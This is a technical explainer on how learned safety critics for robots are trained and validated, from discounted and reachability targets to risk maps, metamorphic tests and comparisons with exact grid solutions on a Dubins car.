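# Validating learned safety critics for robots and testing whether they generalise beyond their training data

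## What a safety critic estimates and what it would mean for it to generalise

A safety critic is a learned function that scores a robot's current state, or that state together with an action the robot is about to take, by the risk of failure later on. Engineers train critics for dangers that they cannot easily write down as rules. Nobody can list every way in which an arm might knock a glass off a table, but a neural network can learn from recorded accidents and near misses to attach a number to each new movement. A safety filter compares that number with a threshold before the movement happens. If the number is acceptable, the action goes ahead. If it isn't, the filter either corrects the action or hands control to a fallback policy, a controller with the single task of keeping the robot out of trouble. (A policy is any rule that picks an action from what the robot observes.)

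The arrangement depends on the critic's estimate being right, including in situations the training data did not contain. The right estimate depends on how far ahead the critic looks and on what controls the robot in the meantime, so two critics can give different estimates for the same state and both be right.

### A car that cannot stop

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) tests a critic on a standard toy problem. A simulated car moves at a constant one metre per second towards a round obstacle with a radius of half a metre. The car cannot brake, so it can avoid the obstacle only by steering. Twenty times a second, its controller chooses between going straight and turning left or right at 1.25 radians per second.

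The failure set is the set of states that count as failure, which here means every position inside the obstacle. The unsafe set is larger and contains every state from which the car can no longer avoid failure. At full lock the car traces a circle with a radius of 0.8 m, so a car heading for the obstacle's centre must start turning at least about 1.02 m from the centre, or 52 cm from the edge, to clear it. A car that is 40 cm from the edge and pointing at the centre has not hit anything yet, but it will crash whatever the controller does. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that violates no constraint now can still lead to states where catastrophe is unavoidable.

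The gap between the failure set and the unsafe set can be wide. In another test, Nakamura and colleagues had a simulated arm reach for a green block wedged between two red ones, counting a toppled red block as failure. In one recorded sequence of 28 steps, a classifier for the failure set fired only at step 28, when the blocks lay flat. The critic's estimate of the unsafe set included the state at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, so the critic could detect the danger 14 steps earlier.

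Distance to the hazard is a poor substitute for a safety value. In *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision*, Chen, Francis and colleagues (2021) trained a critic for a racing car on camera images and speed, and they note that its safety values depend on the car's heading and speed as well as its distance from the edge of the road. On a slippery road, a swerve that clears an obstacle can also send the car into a spin. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with real vehicles in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*. They combine the gap to the obstacle and the stability of the chassis into one margin, in which the worse of the two dominates. Their unsafe set contains every state from which some disturbance would cause failure within the time horizon, however the car steers.

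Terms vary between papers. Several authors, for instance, write "unsafe" for states that belong to the failure set as defined here.

### Two training targets

Most critics learn one of two quantities. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, used discounted failure probability. Let $c$ be 1 if the present state is a failure and 0 otherwise. The critic's score $Q$ for a state and action should then satisfy, on average over what happens next,

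$$Q = c + (1-c)\,\gamma\,Q_{\text{next}}$$

where $Q_{\text{next}}$ is the score of the following state and action, and $\gamma$, the discount, is a number below 1. Training pushes the network towards agreement with this equation on recorded transitions. Nobody has to label a state as "three steps from falling", because the recursion carries the failure signal backwards from the fall. All that the method needs is a yes or no for failure in each state. The filter built on this score draws several candidate actions, throws out those above a risk threshold and picks from the remainder. If none passes, it takes the least risky one.

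The other target comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out which states a system can be kept away from. It needs a graded safety margin $\ell(s)$, positive outside the failure set and negative inside. The value of a state is the smaller of the present margin and the best achievable next value:

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. Unrolled, the equation gives the worst margin along the best available path. For the car, Nakamura and colleagues take as margin the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus 0.25. At 0.9 m from the centre and heading straight for it, the present margin is a comfortable 0.56. The hardest possible turn still brings the car to within 0.40 m of the centre, where the margin is about −0.09, so the value is −0.09 and the state is unsafe. (Some authors, Jiang and colleagues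 among them, flip the sign and let positive numbers mean danger.)

This target also yields a fallback policy, which is to take the action that leads to the highest value at the next step. The usual filter lets the task controller act while the value stays above a threshold and switches to the fallback otherwise. The threshold is zero in theory, but Nakamura and colleagues set it at 0.4 for the simulated blocks and 0.3 on a real arm to leave room for errors.

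### Why a score of 0.1 need not mean one chance in ten

A reachability value has the same units as the margin, so it is not a probability. The discounted score is easier to misread because it lies between 0 and 1. Srinivasan and colleagues describe it as an estimate of the "true probability" that the policy will fail, which would be correct for $\gamma = 1$. With a smaller $\gamma$, a failure that is certain to occur $k$ steps ahead scores $\gamma^k$ rather than 1.

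With the default discount of 0.7 and threshold of 0.1, a certain failure scores 0.70 one step away, 0.118 six steps away and 0.082 seven steps away, so it exceeds the threshold at six steps but not at seven. A 20% chance of failure on the next step scores 0.14, which is higher than the score for a certain failure seven steps away.

When the car drives straight at the obstacle, it passes the point of no return a little over ten steps before contact. With these settings, the score there is about 0.03, and the alarm sounds only six steps before contact, about four steps too late for the fallback policy to prevent the collision. A critic can therefore fit its training target perfectly and still warn too late. Srinivasan and colleagues tuned the discount and threshold to their own robots and never tried them on this car, so the example is no criticism of their results. Halving the threshold to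 0.05 would move the alarm only two steps earlier. Raising the discount to 0.99 instead would move the alarm for a certain failure to 229 steps before contact.

The score can still be read as a probability. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, note that a discount can stand for the chance that an episode continues. A discount of 0.7 then means that every step has a 30% chance of ending the episode at random, and the critic estimates the probability of failing before that cut-off. Few people deploying a robot want to know that probability. Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, had already observed that discounted risk gives more weight to errors in the near future, and they suggested that a learner could also keep an undiscounted estimate.

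Results can be very sensitive to the threshold set on such a score. Nakamura and colleagues trained a critic of this type for the block task and tightened its threshold from 0.1 to 0.05. The share of runs in which a block fell dropped from 28% to 22%, but the share that ended with the task unfinished rose from 4% to 70%. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because they ran this critic as a baseline for their own method and from only 50 starting positions.

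Reachability critics usually carry a discount too. The undiscounted equation is not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates need not pull different initial guesses towards one answer, and this makes it a bad basis for learning. The common remedy blends in the present margin:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\}$$

Since the present margin is never below the worst future one, the blend can only raise the value. A car that can no longer avoid a collision but still has plenty of room around it may get a positive value, so this discount, like the other one, errs towards calling unsafe states safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues more generally that some discounted versions gain convergence by changing what the value means. In practice, people raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, which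 shrinks the error but doesn't quite remove it.

A fixed horizon avoids discounting the score. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay up for the next 25 steps, or half a second, which can be checked against what happens. With a 50-step horizon, the critic became harder to train and tended to be too cautious on unfamiliar terrain. Even a fixed-horizon output should be read as a frequency only with caution. The training gives less weight to falls late in the window, and it feeds the network safe and unsafe examples in a fixed ratio because real falls become rare. These choices help the network learn, but they can pull its output away from how often the robot really falls.

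### The right answer depends on what acts next

Suppose the car is 1.2 m from the obstacle's centre, again heading straight at it. If a fallback policy takes over now and turns hard, the car misses the obstacle by 14 cm. If a slow driver carries on for another quarter of a second before turning, the car crashes. A critic that scores this state as safe is therefore correct for the fallback policy but wrong for the slow driver.

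This makes it hard to choose training data. Srinivasan and colleagues wanted examples of failure, and reckless policies produce many. But if reckless actions follow a cautious one in the data, the critic learns that the cautious action was dangerous. They therefore collected the critic's data with a policy that the critic itself restrains. Early in training, however, the critic was so pessimistic that it rejected most safe actions, so in the implementation they computed the training target with next actions from the unrestrained policy. As a result, the score does not exactly correspond to either the restrained or the unrestrained policy.

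The reachability value does not depend on the task controller, because it assumes the best possible action at every later step. Chen, Francis and colleagues rely on this to train one policy for speed and another for safety. A real robot, however, uses a learned fallback policy, which will be somewhat worse than the best one. They note that during training this makes the learning target too low, which is the cautious direction. The network's own errors can make the estimate too low or too high. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, take the learned policy as it is and look for the states that are safe under it, even if a better controller could keep more states safe.

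That is usually the relevant standard for validation, because a state that an ideal driver could escape is still unsafe for a robot whose fallback policy cannot escape it. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) label actions by this standard in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, where the robot is a simulated ball in a maze and the fallback policy is a brake. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or a block during the action or the braking that follows. Changing the brake therefore changes some of the labels, and a critic that was correct for the old brake will be wrong about those actions if its weights stay the same.

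Training the critic on the fallback policy may not always be the best choice. In *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023), robots learned their task best with a critic trained on an exploratory policy, less well with plain distance to the obstacle, and worst with a critic trained on a recovery policy. However, this comparison measured how well the robots learned the task, not how accurately the critic predicted failure.

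### Counting the errors

A critic with a threshold can make two kinds of error. The false-safe rate is the share of truly unsafe cases that it scores as safe, and the false-unsafe rate is the share of truly safe cases that it scores as unsafe. False-safe errors allow accidents, while false-unsafe errors keep the robot from doing its job, and operators tend to switch off safety systems that do this. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. Either rate alone is not enough to judge a critic, since even a filter that refuses everything has a false-safe rate of zero.

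A false-safe rate depends on its denominator. For the car, Nakamura and colleagues report that their image-based critic is "false safe" in 0.3% of all states. Only 22% of the states were unsafe, so the false-safe rate as used here, the share of unsafe states classified as safe, is about 1.4%. The ground truth is often an estimate too. When Chen, Li and colleagues labelled recordings of humanoid robots, they assumed that a robot still safe at the end of a recording would have stayed safe, and they acknowledge that this can bias the labels.

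How one collects the test cases matters as much. An open-loop test scores the critic's predictions on recorded data without letting it act. This kind of test is easy to run and repeatable, and the outcomes are known because the recorded actions were actually taken. In a closed-loop test, the critic intervenes and so changes what happens next. This matches how the critic is used in practice, but on a physical robot it hides some errors, because blocking an action prevents anyone from seeing whether it would have been harmless.

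A filter's error rate on recorded data can give quite a different impression from its effect on a running planner. One of the filters that Mootz and colleagues compared refused 30% of the safe actions in recorded data. When it supervised the planner that steers the ball, it left the ball stranded in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal, and the share that reached the goal fell to 39%, from 72% without any filter. Part of the reason must be that reaching the goal takes many actions, which gives the filter many chances to refuse a safe one. Another is that the recorded actions were random, unlike the planner's. Ju and colleagues stress that a filter that alters actions also takes the robot to states that its policy would not have reached alone. They keep the filter on during training for that reason, and they penalise the policy for proposing actions that the filter has to change.

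### Critics that work on imagined futures

The car's state is three numbers, but a robot that handles a bag of sweets has camera images, and no one can write down equations for how the sweets slide. Much recent work therefore starts from a world model, a learned model that predicts what the robot will observe after given actions. An encoder compresses each observation into a latent, a list of numbers that summarises the scene, and a second network predicts the next latent from the present one and an action. In a latent safety filter, the critic reads this latent and trains on futures that the world model generates, so the robot need not spill real sweets while the critic learns. Nakamura and colleagues built one for an arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 movements, of which 1,000 were random, 150 were careful lifts and 150 were lifts that spilled, and they labelled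 the visible spills by hand. A classifier on the latent provided the margin $\ell$, and they trained the critic on the reachability target computed with that margin. Such a filter can guard only against outcomes that the world model can predict, and *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) stresses that errors in the model can pass into the critic's values.

### Ways in which a situation can be new

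A critic generalises to a new kind of situation if its false-safe and false-unsafe rates there, at a threshold fixed beforehand, stay close to its rates in situations like those it was trained on. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their filter holds risk below the threshold, but the proof assumes that the critic is accurate and that the training data cover whatever the robot meets later, so it does not establish that the critic generalises. Situations can also be new in several ways, which a single test will not separate.

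The state may be new while everything else stays the same. For example, the car may approach from an angle that is missing from the training data, or it may need an action that is missing. Nakamura and colleagues trained one world model on data in which the car only went straight or turned left. The resulting critic marked states as unsafe if escape required a right turn. Here the gap in the data made the critic too cautious, but a gap could also make a critic not cautious enough.

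The scene may look different from the training data. The team tested the same arm with green and purple Skittles bags instead of red ones, and then with a black cloth over the wooden table. In each case the filter stopped a recorded movement that was known to spill the sweets. The changes altered the images but not the correct answer, and the critic's pre-trained image encoder probably helped. The test was small, since the team replayed a single movement.

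New dynamics are harder to handle because they change the correct answer, even when the scene looks the same. On ice the car's turning circle widens and the unsafe set grows, whether or not the camera shows the ice. When Nakamura and colleagues swapped the Skittles for M&M's, whose bags are stiffer, the filter failed to prevent spills with two varieties, classic and peanut. With the classic bag it began to intervene, but too late. The new colours alone had caused no trouble, so the team suspects the altered dynamics. Critics computed from equations have the same weakness. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, flew a small quadrotor close to the ground and turned on a fan that their model did not include. The safety guarantees hold only while the model is valid, and without a running check on the model,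 the safety controller could let the vehicle hit the ground. Some milder changes do not cause failure. Srinivasan and colleagues raised the foot friction of a simulated four-legged robot by 25%, and their method still worked.

The guarded policy may be new. A critic tied to its own fallback policy should still work in this case, and the Skittles filter worked fairly well. Without retraining, it supervised a human operator, a well-trained policy and a badly trained one. It hardly disturbed the well-trained policy, and it cut the number of runs in which the badly trained one spilled sweets from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15. A new policy also tends to reach new states, since a clumsy controller gets into positions that a skilled one never visits. A new robot body changes even more at once, and *CrossSafe* (2026) is an early attempt at latent safety filters that transfer between bodies.

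Last, the hazard may be new. A critic trained to avoid spills can't be expected to flag a hot stove, however well it predicts spills. Nakamura and colleagues list this as a limit of their method, because each added constraint requires a new value function. It is a little misleading to call this a failure to generalise, since the critic still estimates what it was trained to estimate, but the robot may still endanger people nearby.

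## Checking the critic against human intuition

Before measuring a critic's error rates, engineers usually check whether its scores match a person's sense of danger. They may plot the scores, replay a recorded accident or compare a few scenes. These checks are quick, need no labelled test set and are good at exposing gross mistakes, but they give little information about how often the critic is wrong.

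### Maps of risk

A risk map shows the critic's score as two inputs vary and the others stay fixed. For the simulated car, one fixes the heading, places the car at each point of a grid and colours the point by its score. The line where the score crosses the threshold outlines the critic's estimate of the unsafe set. On a sensible map, this set covers the obstacle and extends out on the side the car approaches from, because a car that has already passed the obstacle is in no danger from it.

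Nakamura and colleagues drew such maps for headings of 0 and 90 degrees. Each point on the maps for their image-based critic stands for an encoded camera image, because the critic takes a latent of 544 numbers as input and an arbitrary list of 544 numbers may not correspond to any real view.

Even two maps, for headings of 0 and 90 degrees, can expose several bugs. If someone has confused the two sign conventions, the obstacle appears safe and the area around it unsafe. If the failure labels are wrong, the unsafe region is in the wrong place. If the critic ignores the heading, the two maps look identical. Because the obstacle is round, the correct map for 90 degrees is the map for 0 degrees rotated by a quarter turn.

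But an error at 45 degrees appears on neither map. The number of maps needed to show every combination of inputs grows quickly with the number of inputs. Twelve inputs with ten values each would need ten billion maps. Someone therefore has to choose the fixed values, and would naturally choose typical ones, such as level ground, where the critic probably had plenty of training data.

### Traces of a recorded failure

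A risk trace plots the critic's score over time. To produce one, researchers run the critic on every frame of a recording that ends in failure, without letting it act. They then check that the alarm comes before the failure, but not far too early.

The toppling blocks are a good example, with the critic firing at step 14 and the failure classifier only at step 28. Nakamura and colleagues chose a sequence of actions that they knew would end badly and noted the sign of both outputs at each step. (A block counts as fallen when it leans to within one radian, or 57 degrees, of the table.)

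The critic raised its alarm at step 14 and the classifier at step 28, so the critic had not merely copied the classifier. The trace is weaker evidence that step 14 is the right moment. A negative value means that no action could still save the blocks, but the recording shows only that they fell under the actions the arm took. One could test this by resetting the simulator to step 14 and searching for a sequence of actions that keeps the blocks upright, then repeating the search from earlier steps to see whether the alarm came too late.

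A single recording of a failure is also little help in detecting false alarms. The task allows the arm to touch, push and tilt the red blocks. A critic that raised an alarm at every hard push would have produced much the same trace, and only recordings in which the blocks wobble but stay up could reveal this fault. A convincing trace does not guarantee a good filter either. In 50 runs with the filter on, a block still fell in 20%, compared with 36% without it.

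Traces can also help diagnose a fault. In the tests with unfamiliar bags of sweets, the filter's interventions followed a similar pattern for every colour of Skittles bag but a noticeably different one for the M&M's. That difference pointed to the problem that the spills confirmed.

A risk curve that rises before a crash is weak evidence that a model has recognised the danger if the model was penalised in training for falling curves. *RiskProp* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to anticipate crashes from dashcam video, and one of its training penalties applies whenever a later frame of an accident video gets a lower risk than an earlier one. It is reasonable to assume that risk doesn't fall in the lead-up to most crashes, and the penalty makes the curves smoother, but it also means that the rise is partly a product of the penalty. Ju and colleagues similarly penalise their critic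 if its safety score rises on the way to a fall.

### One rollout on unfamiliar ground

Ju and colleagues trained their critic for a four-legged robot on flat ground and tested it on uneven ground with stronger pushes. They plot its predictions for one representative run under the test conditions. The critic consists of five networks, and the plot shows each network's prediction, the spread of those predictions and a cautious combined estimate. The combined estimate drops sharply when the spread peaks, and the filter makes most of its corrections at those times.

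That looks right, but the match partly reflects how the combined estimate is calculated. It is in effect the average of the lowest two of the five predictions, so disagreement among them tends to lower it whether or not the robot is in danger. The filter was also active, so nobody knows whether the robot would have fallen without it.

The appendix has a more informative rollout, for a variant that predicts the next state with a standard simulator model and then scores that prediction. The plot compares this score with the critic's score for the state that actually followed. Around steps 175 to 190, the predicted state's score fell to about 0.5 while the actual state's score stayed close to 1, and the filter made corrections that were probably unnecessary. The simulator model's predictions caused this gap. Ju and colleagues call the second curve the ground truth, but it comes from the same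 critic, so the plot can't reveal errors that the critic makes in both cases.

The appendix also scores the critic itself over many episodes with pushes, alongside SafeFall, an earlier method for predicting falls:

| | Critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | Critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% |
| Unsafe episodes called safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
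| Safe episodes called unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Steps of warning before a fall | 30.0 | 12.1 | 24.8 | 16.8 |

The critic's false-safe rate more than doubles on uneven ground, which people could not have predicted from the rollout. However, the figures need some caution because they are inconsistent. If the critic misses 8.0% of unsafe episodes and wrongly flags 7.4% of safe ones, its accuracy must be between 92% and 93%, whatever the mix of episodes. If the two errors are instead shares of all episodes, its accuracy should be about 85%. Neither is close to the reported accuracy of 61.6%, so at least one figure must not match its stated definition.

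The warning times are also odd. With the 25-step window that Ju and colleagues recommend, a state 30 steps before a fall is labelled "safe", so the average warning on flat ground comes before the period that the critic was trained to classify as dangerous. The extra time may be useful to the filter, but these alarms are premature by the critic's training labels.

### Ranking scenes by risk

When scores have no units, we can check only their order. *Semantic-Metric Bayesian Risk Fields* (Chen, Dominguez-Kuhne et al., 2025) presents a model that takes a camera image and the name of the object a robot is holding, and gives every pixel a risk score. The model is not strictly a safety critic because, much like the margin $\ell$, it scores the present scene without predicting what happens next. But it shows the same validation problem especially clearly, because its training data contain no accidents.

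The model combines two estimates into a quantity called viability:

$$v(d,\varphi) = P(D < d \mid \text{safe}, \varphi)\; P(\text{safe} \mid \varphi)$$

Here $\varphi$ is the pair of objects, $d$ is the distance between them, and $D$ is the distance people keep when they handle the pair safely. Risk is high where viability is low. The first factor comes from seven short videos of a person moving objects on a table. The second comes from a language model, which rated about 60,000 pairs of objects from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe).

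To test the ranking, Chen and colleagues filmed a cup on its way to five different shelves. The model gave the highest risk score to the shelf with a laptop (0.62), followed by those with a keyboard (0.57), books (0.53), a notepad (0.48) and stationery (0.45). Seventeen people watched the videos and ranked them. The model's most and least risky shelves matched theirs. Its results also matched theirs in a kitchen, where the laptop ranked as most risky and the fridge as least.

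Random guessing would get all four choices right only once in 400 attempts, so this is probably not luck. But there were only four choices, all for the same held object, and the comparison ignored the order in between. In the kitchen, the laptop scored only slightly higher than the coffee maker, 0.599 to 0.589.

The risk images also look sensible for objects that never appeared in the videos, such as a box cutter, a keyboard and an umbrella. This is limited evidence of generalisation, because all three are on the list of 338 kinds of object used for the language model's pairs. A drone is a better example of a new object, because it appeared in neither source.

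The team also used the risk scores in a motion planner for 16 trials and asked 14 people to rate the results. The planner's movements got the best rating 134 times out of 224, and a human operator's got it 62 times. Such ratings measure how risky a movement looks, which may differ from how often it would cause a spill.

### Turning a hunch into an automatic test

In a directional test, the evaluator changes one feature of a scene and predicts which way the score should move. Suppose the simulated car is 1.2 m from the obstacle's centre and heading straight for it. At one metre per second, it can still turn away. At two metres per second, with the same turning rate, its tightest circle has a radius of 1.6 m. It would have to start turning 1.36 m from the obstacle's centre, so it will crash. The risk score should therefore be higher at the higher speed, and the evaluator can predict this without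 knowing the correct score for either state.

People often run this test by eye. *PRISMA* (2023), which presents a method for deriving crash-risk measures from data and simulation, plots risk against the time left before a collision for three differences in speed. Risk rises as the time shrinks and as the speed difference grows, which matches intuition.

Software engineers have a systematic version called metamorphic testing, designed for programs whose correct output nobody can specify. *Gimitest* (2026), a tool for testing learned policies, defines a metamorphic relation for a program $P$ and two inputs $x$ and $y$ as

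$$r_i(x,y) \Rightarrow r_o(P(x),P(y))$$

For the car, $r_i$ could be "same position and heading, but the car is faster in $y$", and $r_o$ could be "the risk for $y$ is at least the risk for $x$". A script can then generate thousands of scenes, speed up the car in each, score both versions and list every pair that breaks the rule. The team can rerun the script whenever it retrains the critic.

Relations can also require that the critic's output stay the same. The toy car can turn left and right equally well, so a state and its mirror image are equally safe. The critic that Nakamura and colleagues trained without right turns would fail this test, which would reveal the gap in its training data without requiring an exact solution. But strict equality is usually too demanding a standard for a neural network. *DeepTest* (2017) checked whether driving networks kept the same steering angle when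 the weather in the image changed, and it allowed some variation to avoid many false alarms.

Random pairs may miss rare violations, so Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models*, search for them. They fit a decision tree to the model's outputs, use a logic solver to find a pair for which the tree breaks the rule, and test that pair on the real model. If the real model follows the rule on that pair, they use its outputs to improve the tree and search again. They also show that a model can break the rule even when its training data follow it. In their example, longer job contracts never go with smaller loans in the training data, but a decision tree that fits the data perfectly offers a smaller loan when the contract gets longer.

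*Gimitest* notes that a correct critic must pass these tests, but passing them doesn't prove that a critic is correct. A critic that gives every scene the same score never breaks a rule that one scene must be "at least as risky" as another, so some tests should require a minimum change in score. Other models pass by design. In the risk fields from human videos, the formula makes risk fall with distance, so a distance test would check how well the network follows the formula, not whether the assumption is true. It isn't always true, because a glass held farther above a stone floor is more likely to break if it falls.

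Relations about speed also have exceptions. For example, a car already crossing a lorry's path may be safer if it accelerates. *AutoMT* (2025), which uses language models to turn traffic rules into tests for driving networks, produced the relation that a car should slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears. This is wrong for a car already travelling at 40 km/h. Adding a condition fixes the problem, and *AutoMT* selects only scenes in which the car exceeds the limit.

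Despite these problems, the tests find faults that ordinary success checks miss. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) found that success checks mostly caught unfinished tasks, while metamorphic tests caught more faults in how the robot moved and handled objects.

### When people are wrong or disagree

All these checks assume that people can recognise danger. McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, using a simulated car that, like the earlier one, could only steer. Participants drove it for a minute, then watched it approach obstacles and stepped in when they thought it necessary. Of 440 interventions, 397 came while the car could still have avoided the obstacle by itself.

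Some of this was surely deliberate caution. Even so, a perfectly accurate critic would look reckless to these people, and a critic tuned to match their judgements would have a high false-unsafe rate. We can't learn from the study how often people are overconfident, because McPherson and colleagues excluded participants whose apparent safe set was less cautious than the true one. Intuition is probably even worse for unfamiliar dynamics. Few people could tell from a photograph, for example, whether a stiffer bag of sweets will spill sooner.

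People also disagree with each other. For *AutoMT*, 15 licensed drivers judged whether a driving network had reacted reasonably to a change in the scene. Their verdicts matched the automatic test in 66% of cases, where chance would give about 50%. For instance, when the test added snow and the network kept its speed, the test reported a violation but drivers saw no problem. Agreement among the drivers was only 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three testing experts who compared the relations with California's written traffic rules reached 0.94, so the drivers' low agreement seems to come from the difficulty of judging what is reasonable rather than from rating in general.

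Larger samples do not necessarily help. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model's safety classes for street images with 3,669 human ratings. The average ratings followed the predicted order, but the correlation per image was only 0.26.

### Hazards that nobody can define

The best argument for using human intuition is that some hazards have no other standard. No equation gives the safe distance between a cup of water and a laptop, and if people consistently find one shelf riskier than another, a household robot should probably respect that.

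This defence works better for the failure set than for the unsafe set. People have some authority over what counts as a failure, and Nakamura and colleagues used it when they labelled visible spills by hand. But whether a particular tug on the bag will lead to a spill is a prediction, which researchers can test by pulling the bag. Nobody will run that experiment with a knife near a person's hand, so human ratings may remain the best evidence available. In that case, it makes sense to collect ratings from many people who have not seen the critic's scores, and to report how closely the raters agree.

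## Comparing the critic with exact solutions on small problems

If a problem is small enough, a computer can work out the correct label for every state and compare the critic's labels with them to find the percentage that are wrong. Someone looking at a risk map can tell whether it looks sensible, but not whether 1% or 5% of it is wrong.

### Solving the problem on a grid

The car that cannot brake, known as a Dubins car, is a standard control engineering benchmark with only three state variables: two coordinates and a heading. To find its unsafe set, a solver uses a grid of states. For example, 100 evenly spaced values for each variable give a million grid points. Each point's initial value is its present margin $\ell$. For every point, the solver computes where each of the three steering commands would take the car in the next twentieth of a second and estimates the values there by interpolating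 between grid points. It then updates the point's value with the reachability equation.

After n sweeps, the values account for n steps of motion. Negative values spread outwards from the obstacle until the values stop changing, and the points that are then negative make up the unsafe set. The solver needs no discount because its values start at the margin and can only fall.

The "exact" solution is only as accurate as its grid allows. The solver can be checked against a car heading at the obstacle's centre, for which the boundary should lie 1.02 m from the centre. Shifting the whole boundary by one centimetre would relabel nearly 1% of all states, so differences of a few tenths of a percent between critics could come from a coarse grid. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, allow for this by counting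 a state as false-safe only if the error exceeds the grid's tolerance.

Each extra state variable multiplies the number of grid points by 100. Six variables need $10^{12}$ points, or four terabytes at four bytes each, and ten need $10^{20}$. A grid over the image-based critic's 544-dimensional latent would need $10^{1088}$. Jang and Xiao report that a grid solver took 53 to 248 milliseconds on their three-dimensional car problems, but they put the limit for grids at six variables. Chen, Francis and colleagues put it at four or five.

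### The image-based critic against the exact answer

Nakamura and colleagues trained two critics for the car with the same learning code. One received the true position, heading and margin. The other received a latent computed from a small image and the heading, learned its margin from labelled images, and trained on a world model's imagined futures. Any loss of accuracy in the image-based critic should therefore come from the learned world model and classifier. The team compared the sign of each critic's value with the sign on the grid:

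| | Image-based critic | True-state critic |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, called safe | 75.9% | 77.1% |
| Unsafe, called safe | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Safe, called unsafe | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe, called unsafe | 21.7% | 20.9% |
| False-safe rate | 1.4% | 5.0% |
| False-unsafe rate | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| F1 score | 0.984 | 0.987 |

The first four rows are the team's reported shares of all states. The two rates come from dividing these shares. For example, the true-state critic missed 1.1 out of 22.0, or 5.0%.

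The F1 scores barely reflect this difference. F1 is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Here "safe" is the positive class, so the large and easy safe region dominates the score, and a missed danger lowers it no more than a false alarm does. With "unsafe" as the positive class, the same tables would give F1 scores of about 0.95 and 0.96.

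At a threshold of zero, the image-based critic classified 23.8% of states as unsafe, compared with 21.7% for the true-state critic, so it was more cautious. A slightly higher threshold for the true-state critic might have reversed their ranking, so the result doesn't show that images are better than the true state.

Easy cases also lower both false-safe rates. About 71% of this car's unsafe set is the obstacle itself, where the car has already crashed, based on the geometry of its turning circle. A safety filter is meant to catch the other 29%. If all the misses were in that 29%, the critics missed about 5% and 17% of it.

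### The gap between the critic and its fallback policy

Nakamura and colleagues then tested the fallback policies from 250 starting states in which the exact controller stays safe. The image-based critic's policy kept the car safe from 240 of them, and the true-state critic's policy from 246. The critic with fewer false-safe errors had the slightly worse fallback policy. If the starting states had been independent random draws, a gap of this size would occur by chance about once in six comparisons. But a critic can make fewer false-safe errors and still have a worse fallback policy for reasons other than chance.

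A critic's label depends on whether the value is above the threshold, while its fallback policy depends on which action has the highest next value. Subtracting 0.05 from every value would make the critic more cautious without changing the fallback policy. Small errors that vary between nearby states can leave nearly every label correct but make the fallback policy steer badly. A car heading straight at the obstacle's centre can escape to the left or right, but it must keep to one direction. If the errors make left look better at one step and right at the next, the car keeps changing direction and hits the obstacle, even though it started in a state that the critic correctly called safe.

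Jang and Xiao found the same gap with DeepReach, a method that trains a network to satisfy the reachability equation. When they trained it separately for each arrangement of obstacles, it had no false-safe states on the grid, but its own policy still collided in 0.2% to 0.7% of runs that started from states it classified as safe.

### Agreeing with the best policy or with the learned one

A grid solution assumes the best possible steering, but a robot relies on its learned fallback policy. If the 250 starts were representative of all safe states, the image-based fallback policy would fail from 4% of safe states, or about 3% of all states. Counting those states as unsafe for this robot puts the image-based critic's false-safe rate between 5% and 14%, depending on how many of them it already flags. The range for the true-state critic is 7% to 10%, so the critics may not rank in the order the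 table shows.

Researchers can measure a critic's agreement with the learned policy without a grid by running the policy from many states and recording where it fails, but the resulting error rates can mislead. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* that these rates measure whether the value and the policy are consistent with each other. In one of their tests, two cars approach each other at a bottleneck caused by a stranded vehicle, and the starts are chosen so that safe passage is always possible. Their policy failed in 286 of 100,000 runs. The critic had called every start safe, including those 286, so its false positive rate was 100%. A competing method called none of the starts safe, so its false positive rate was 0%, although its policy succeeded in only 2.5% of runs.

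Park and Tu (2026), in *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, test each critic's safe region by running its controller from a million starts, and also compute the critic's relative error where the true value is available. On a 40-dimensional problem, the simplest training method produced a critic whose safe region did not overlap with the starts from which its controller succeeded. The controller still succeeded from 38.8% of starts, close to the best method's 39.9%. It uses only the slope of the critic's value, whose direction can be right even when the value is far off.

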